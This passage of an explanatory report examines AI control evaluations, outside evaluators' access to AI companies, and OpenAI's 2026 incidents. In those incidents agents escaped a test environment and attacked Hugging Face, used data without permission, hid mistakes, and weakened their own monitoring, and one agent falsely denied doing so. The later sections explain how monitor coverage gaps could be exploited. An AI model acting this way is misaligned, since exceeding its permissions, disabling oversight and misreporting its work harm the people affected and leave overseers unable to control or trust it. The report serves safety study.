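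Testing at companies had to wait until they had capable agents doing real work, because before then there was little to monitor. Outsiders also need a company's permission to attack its systems. A better definition wasn't needed, since the game was ready in 2023 and a person can play the AI's part. The conference's opening speaker raised the possibility that the field lacks willing companies more than it lacks safety techniques. If so, defining control as a game helped researchers run their own experiments quickly but couldn't do much to speed up adoption.

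### Playing the AI inside a company

In the Anthropic test, METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of the company's monitoring and security systems, with substantial access to its staff and infrastructure. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that a person could beat the monitors with modest effort but that current models would find it very hard, because monitors that could also see the person's planning would have caught the attack almost immediately.

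A human red team therefore has a large advantage over today's models because people can think in private. This makes the test stricter than real use, as a good control evaluation should be. The test will stay stricter only as long as models plan in text that a monitor can read and trust. Bowen Baker of OpenAI told the conference that this ability to monitor models' planning is fragile, and Aryan Bhatt warned that without it many current techniques would need substantial changes or become obsolete.

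METR and Redwood ran a similar pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The researchers worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

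OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, which OpenAI had the right to redact, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. Such a summary can show that weaknesses existed, but outsiders can't use it to estimate how often an attack would succeed or how much the safeguards reduced useful work, both of which Redwood's first experiment measured. Kulveit had worried that such evidence would reach only a company's safety team, and in this case most of the detail did stay there.

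### Who can look, and who decides what to publish

Besides attacking companies' safeguards, outside reviewers have checked companies' written arguments that their models are safe enough. For its October 2025 review of Anthropic's first sabotage risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. For its next review, in March 2026, METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* extended this kind of review to four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought.

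Anthropic went further that October, giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the access that its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it will let outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover.

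Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers. Evaluators in that tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report from November, shows how much the right to redact can matter, even with this access. The report is about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, not about control. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could at least disclose that this evidence had been redacted, which the terms of the OpenAI pilot would not have allowed.

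METR also disagreed with Anthropic even though the company had given it access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has four assessors:

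- Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports.
- METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the inside of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, as IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes, but it will also publish findings.

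Apollo's project is especially relevant to control. It will assess four claims from the announcement, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Three are that training didn't reward models for trying to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such attempts, and that none have happened in internal use. The fourth is that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Control researchers normally assume that a model would try, but Apollo will look for evidence on both whether models try and whether monitors could detect it.

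OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Critics quickly pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had narrow assignments, that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the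 assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

The assessors' results aren't out, so it's too early to judge their work. OpenAI linked the arrangement to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies had signed in September, and the arrangement also followed a summer of serious incidents. METR's work at Anthropic in March came before both the accord and the incidents, so outside pressure explains why such work expanded better than why it started.

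### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Martin (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* that OpenAI learned of the attack only weeks later, from Hugging Face.

OpenAI then set up a page for reporting misbehaviour by its agents. By 16 October it listed 19 cases, including some in which agents used systems or data without permission and some in which they hid their mistakes. Most had happened in May or June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that OpenAI did not learn of three of the four newest cases, all from June, until August or September.

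These delays matter because many control evaluations count a red team's attempt as stopped if the monitor flags it, which assumes that somebody responds to the flag. In a company, an alert that nobody acts on for two months doesn't stop anything. A monitor also can't flag work that it doesn't cover. After the incidents, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, so some of that traffic was presumably unmonitored before.

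In June, METR (2026) credited OpenAI's extensive internal monitoring with revealing relevant incidents, and the company with sharing them.

On 20 October, OpenAI described two more cases, from earlier that month, in which agents doing ordinary coding work had weakened the monitoring itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then read routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One later falsely told its user that it hadn't weakened them. OpenAI didn't rate either case at its highest level of severity. It had also seen several cases of agents starting new software without monitoring, which CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes as a gap in OpenAI's oversight.

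OpenAI now plans to require a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for the monitoring of every category of work that agents launch. Work that does not meet this requirement would stop automatically, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

### Was any of this scheming?

The view at the April 2026 conference was that most AI misbehaviour today is not motivated by scheming. OpenAI had reported no scheming among its internal coding agents, although it had found other misbehaviour. Seven months before the conference, OpenAI had said in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that the most common failures were simple deceptions, such as pretending to have finished a task, and that seriously harmful scheming was a future risk.

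The October cases could fit that view. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) quotes OpenAI's suggestion that they might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too determined to finish the job. But OpenAI also said it had no satisfying explanation, and it is building tests for whether its models have a particular tendency to avoid monitoring.

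The conference took place before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and some people have become more worried since. In lectures he and Wiblin published in November, Paul Christiano argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and will cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Christiano now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking personally. He thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main things missing were the ambition to take over completely and a view of humans as obstacles.

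A model like this doesn't fully fit either category. It has no long-term plan to hide, so it isn't a schemer in the usual sense, but it may still deliberately deceive its overseers when that helps its score. At the conference, Alex Mallen described similar "fitness seekers", which aim mostly to do well on the current task and would cause harm in different ways, such as by doing sloppy work on tasks that are hard to check.

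### Whether tests for schemers help with careless agents

If safeguards can stop a capable opponent who is trying hard, they should usually stop an agent that stumbles into the same action. Switching off a monitor has the same effect whatever the reason, and a competent red team would probably try it early. In this respect, the October incidents support testing against an adversary, even if neither agent was scheming.

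Such tests are also good at exposing gaps in coverage. Suppose a monitor sees 90 per cent of the agents' work and catches 99 per cent of the misbehaviour it sees. If careless mistakes are spread evenly over the work, the share it catches is

0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 89%

A schemer that knew where the gap was would do all its harm there, and the monitor would catch none of it. A red team free to attack anywhere would therefore find the gap quickly, and closing it would also help catch careless mistakes. If the red team tested only the monitored part, it would miss the gap and report a 99 per cent catch rate. Rein's test at Anthropic covered only a subset of the company's systems. That is reasonable for three weeks' work, but it doesn't show whether the other systems have such gaps.

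In other ways, careless agents need their own tests. A red team looks for the attacks that do the most damage, so it has little reason to study harm that no schemer would bother with, such as an agent taking unauthorized data to answer a routine question. A monitor that looks for signs of deception might also pass an agent that sincerely believes it has permission. OpenAI's monitoring for customers targets this problem more directly. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the system checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly when a mistake could be serious, such as when the agent transfers sensitive data. The system reviews the agent's reasoning and actions without making it wait for approval. It can stop a conversation if it finds a possible problem, but it can also miss some.

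Careless agents may also misbehave much more often than scheming ones. A company that caught a schemer might sensibly stop using the model. But if it runs 10,000 agent tasks a day and one in a thousand involves a careless breach, it will have about ten breaches a day, and it can't shut everything down each time. It needs milder responses, such as blocking a single action, and a test designed around one catastrophic attempt won't show whether those responses work well.

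Reasoning in the other direction, from success with careless agents to safety against schemers, is riskier because an agent that isn't hiding anything is much easier to catch. According to the conference report, work on current misbehaviour doesn't transfer cleanly to the more dangerous situations that the field is preparing for.

### Reading the incident record

The published cases can't show how common misbehaviour is. OpenAI has said that its reports describe individual instances, are not comprehensive, and shouldn't be used as evidence of frequency. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* says that the company acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them, and chose not to disclose at least one it knew about. OpenAI said the undisclosed case wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.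 California alleges 80 incidents in a lawsuit, about four times as many as OpenAI had listed in October, though the state may be counting differently.

Incident counts would be hard to compare even if companies published every incident they found. Suppose one company has 100 incidents and its monitoring finds 80, while another has 200 and finds 20. The second company will look four times safer although it has twice as many incidents. A falling count is also ambiguous. METR wrote in June that if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, it might become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

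Investigators may miss things too. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, described the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Three researchers had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

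There is also no comparison group, so nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without METR and Redwood's pilot. The October incidents, which came two months after the pilot finished, don't show that it failed. The evaluators had assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it at the time.

OpenAI could have learned more by first introducing its wider monitoring in a random half of its internal projects and having reviewers search both halves equally thoroughly for misbehaviour. But the other half would have gone without the new monitoring for a while, which would have been hard to defend just after agents had attacked another company.
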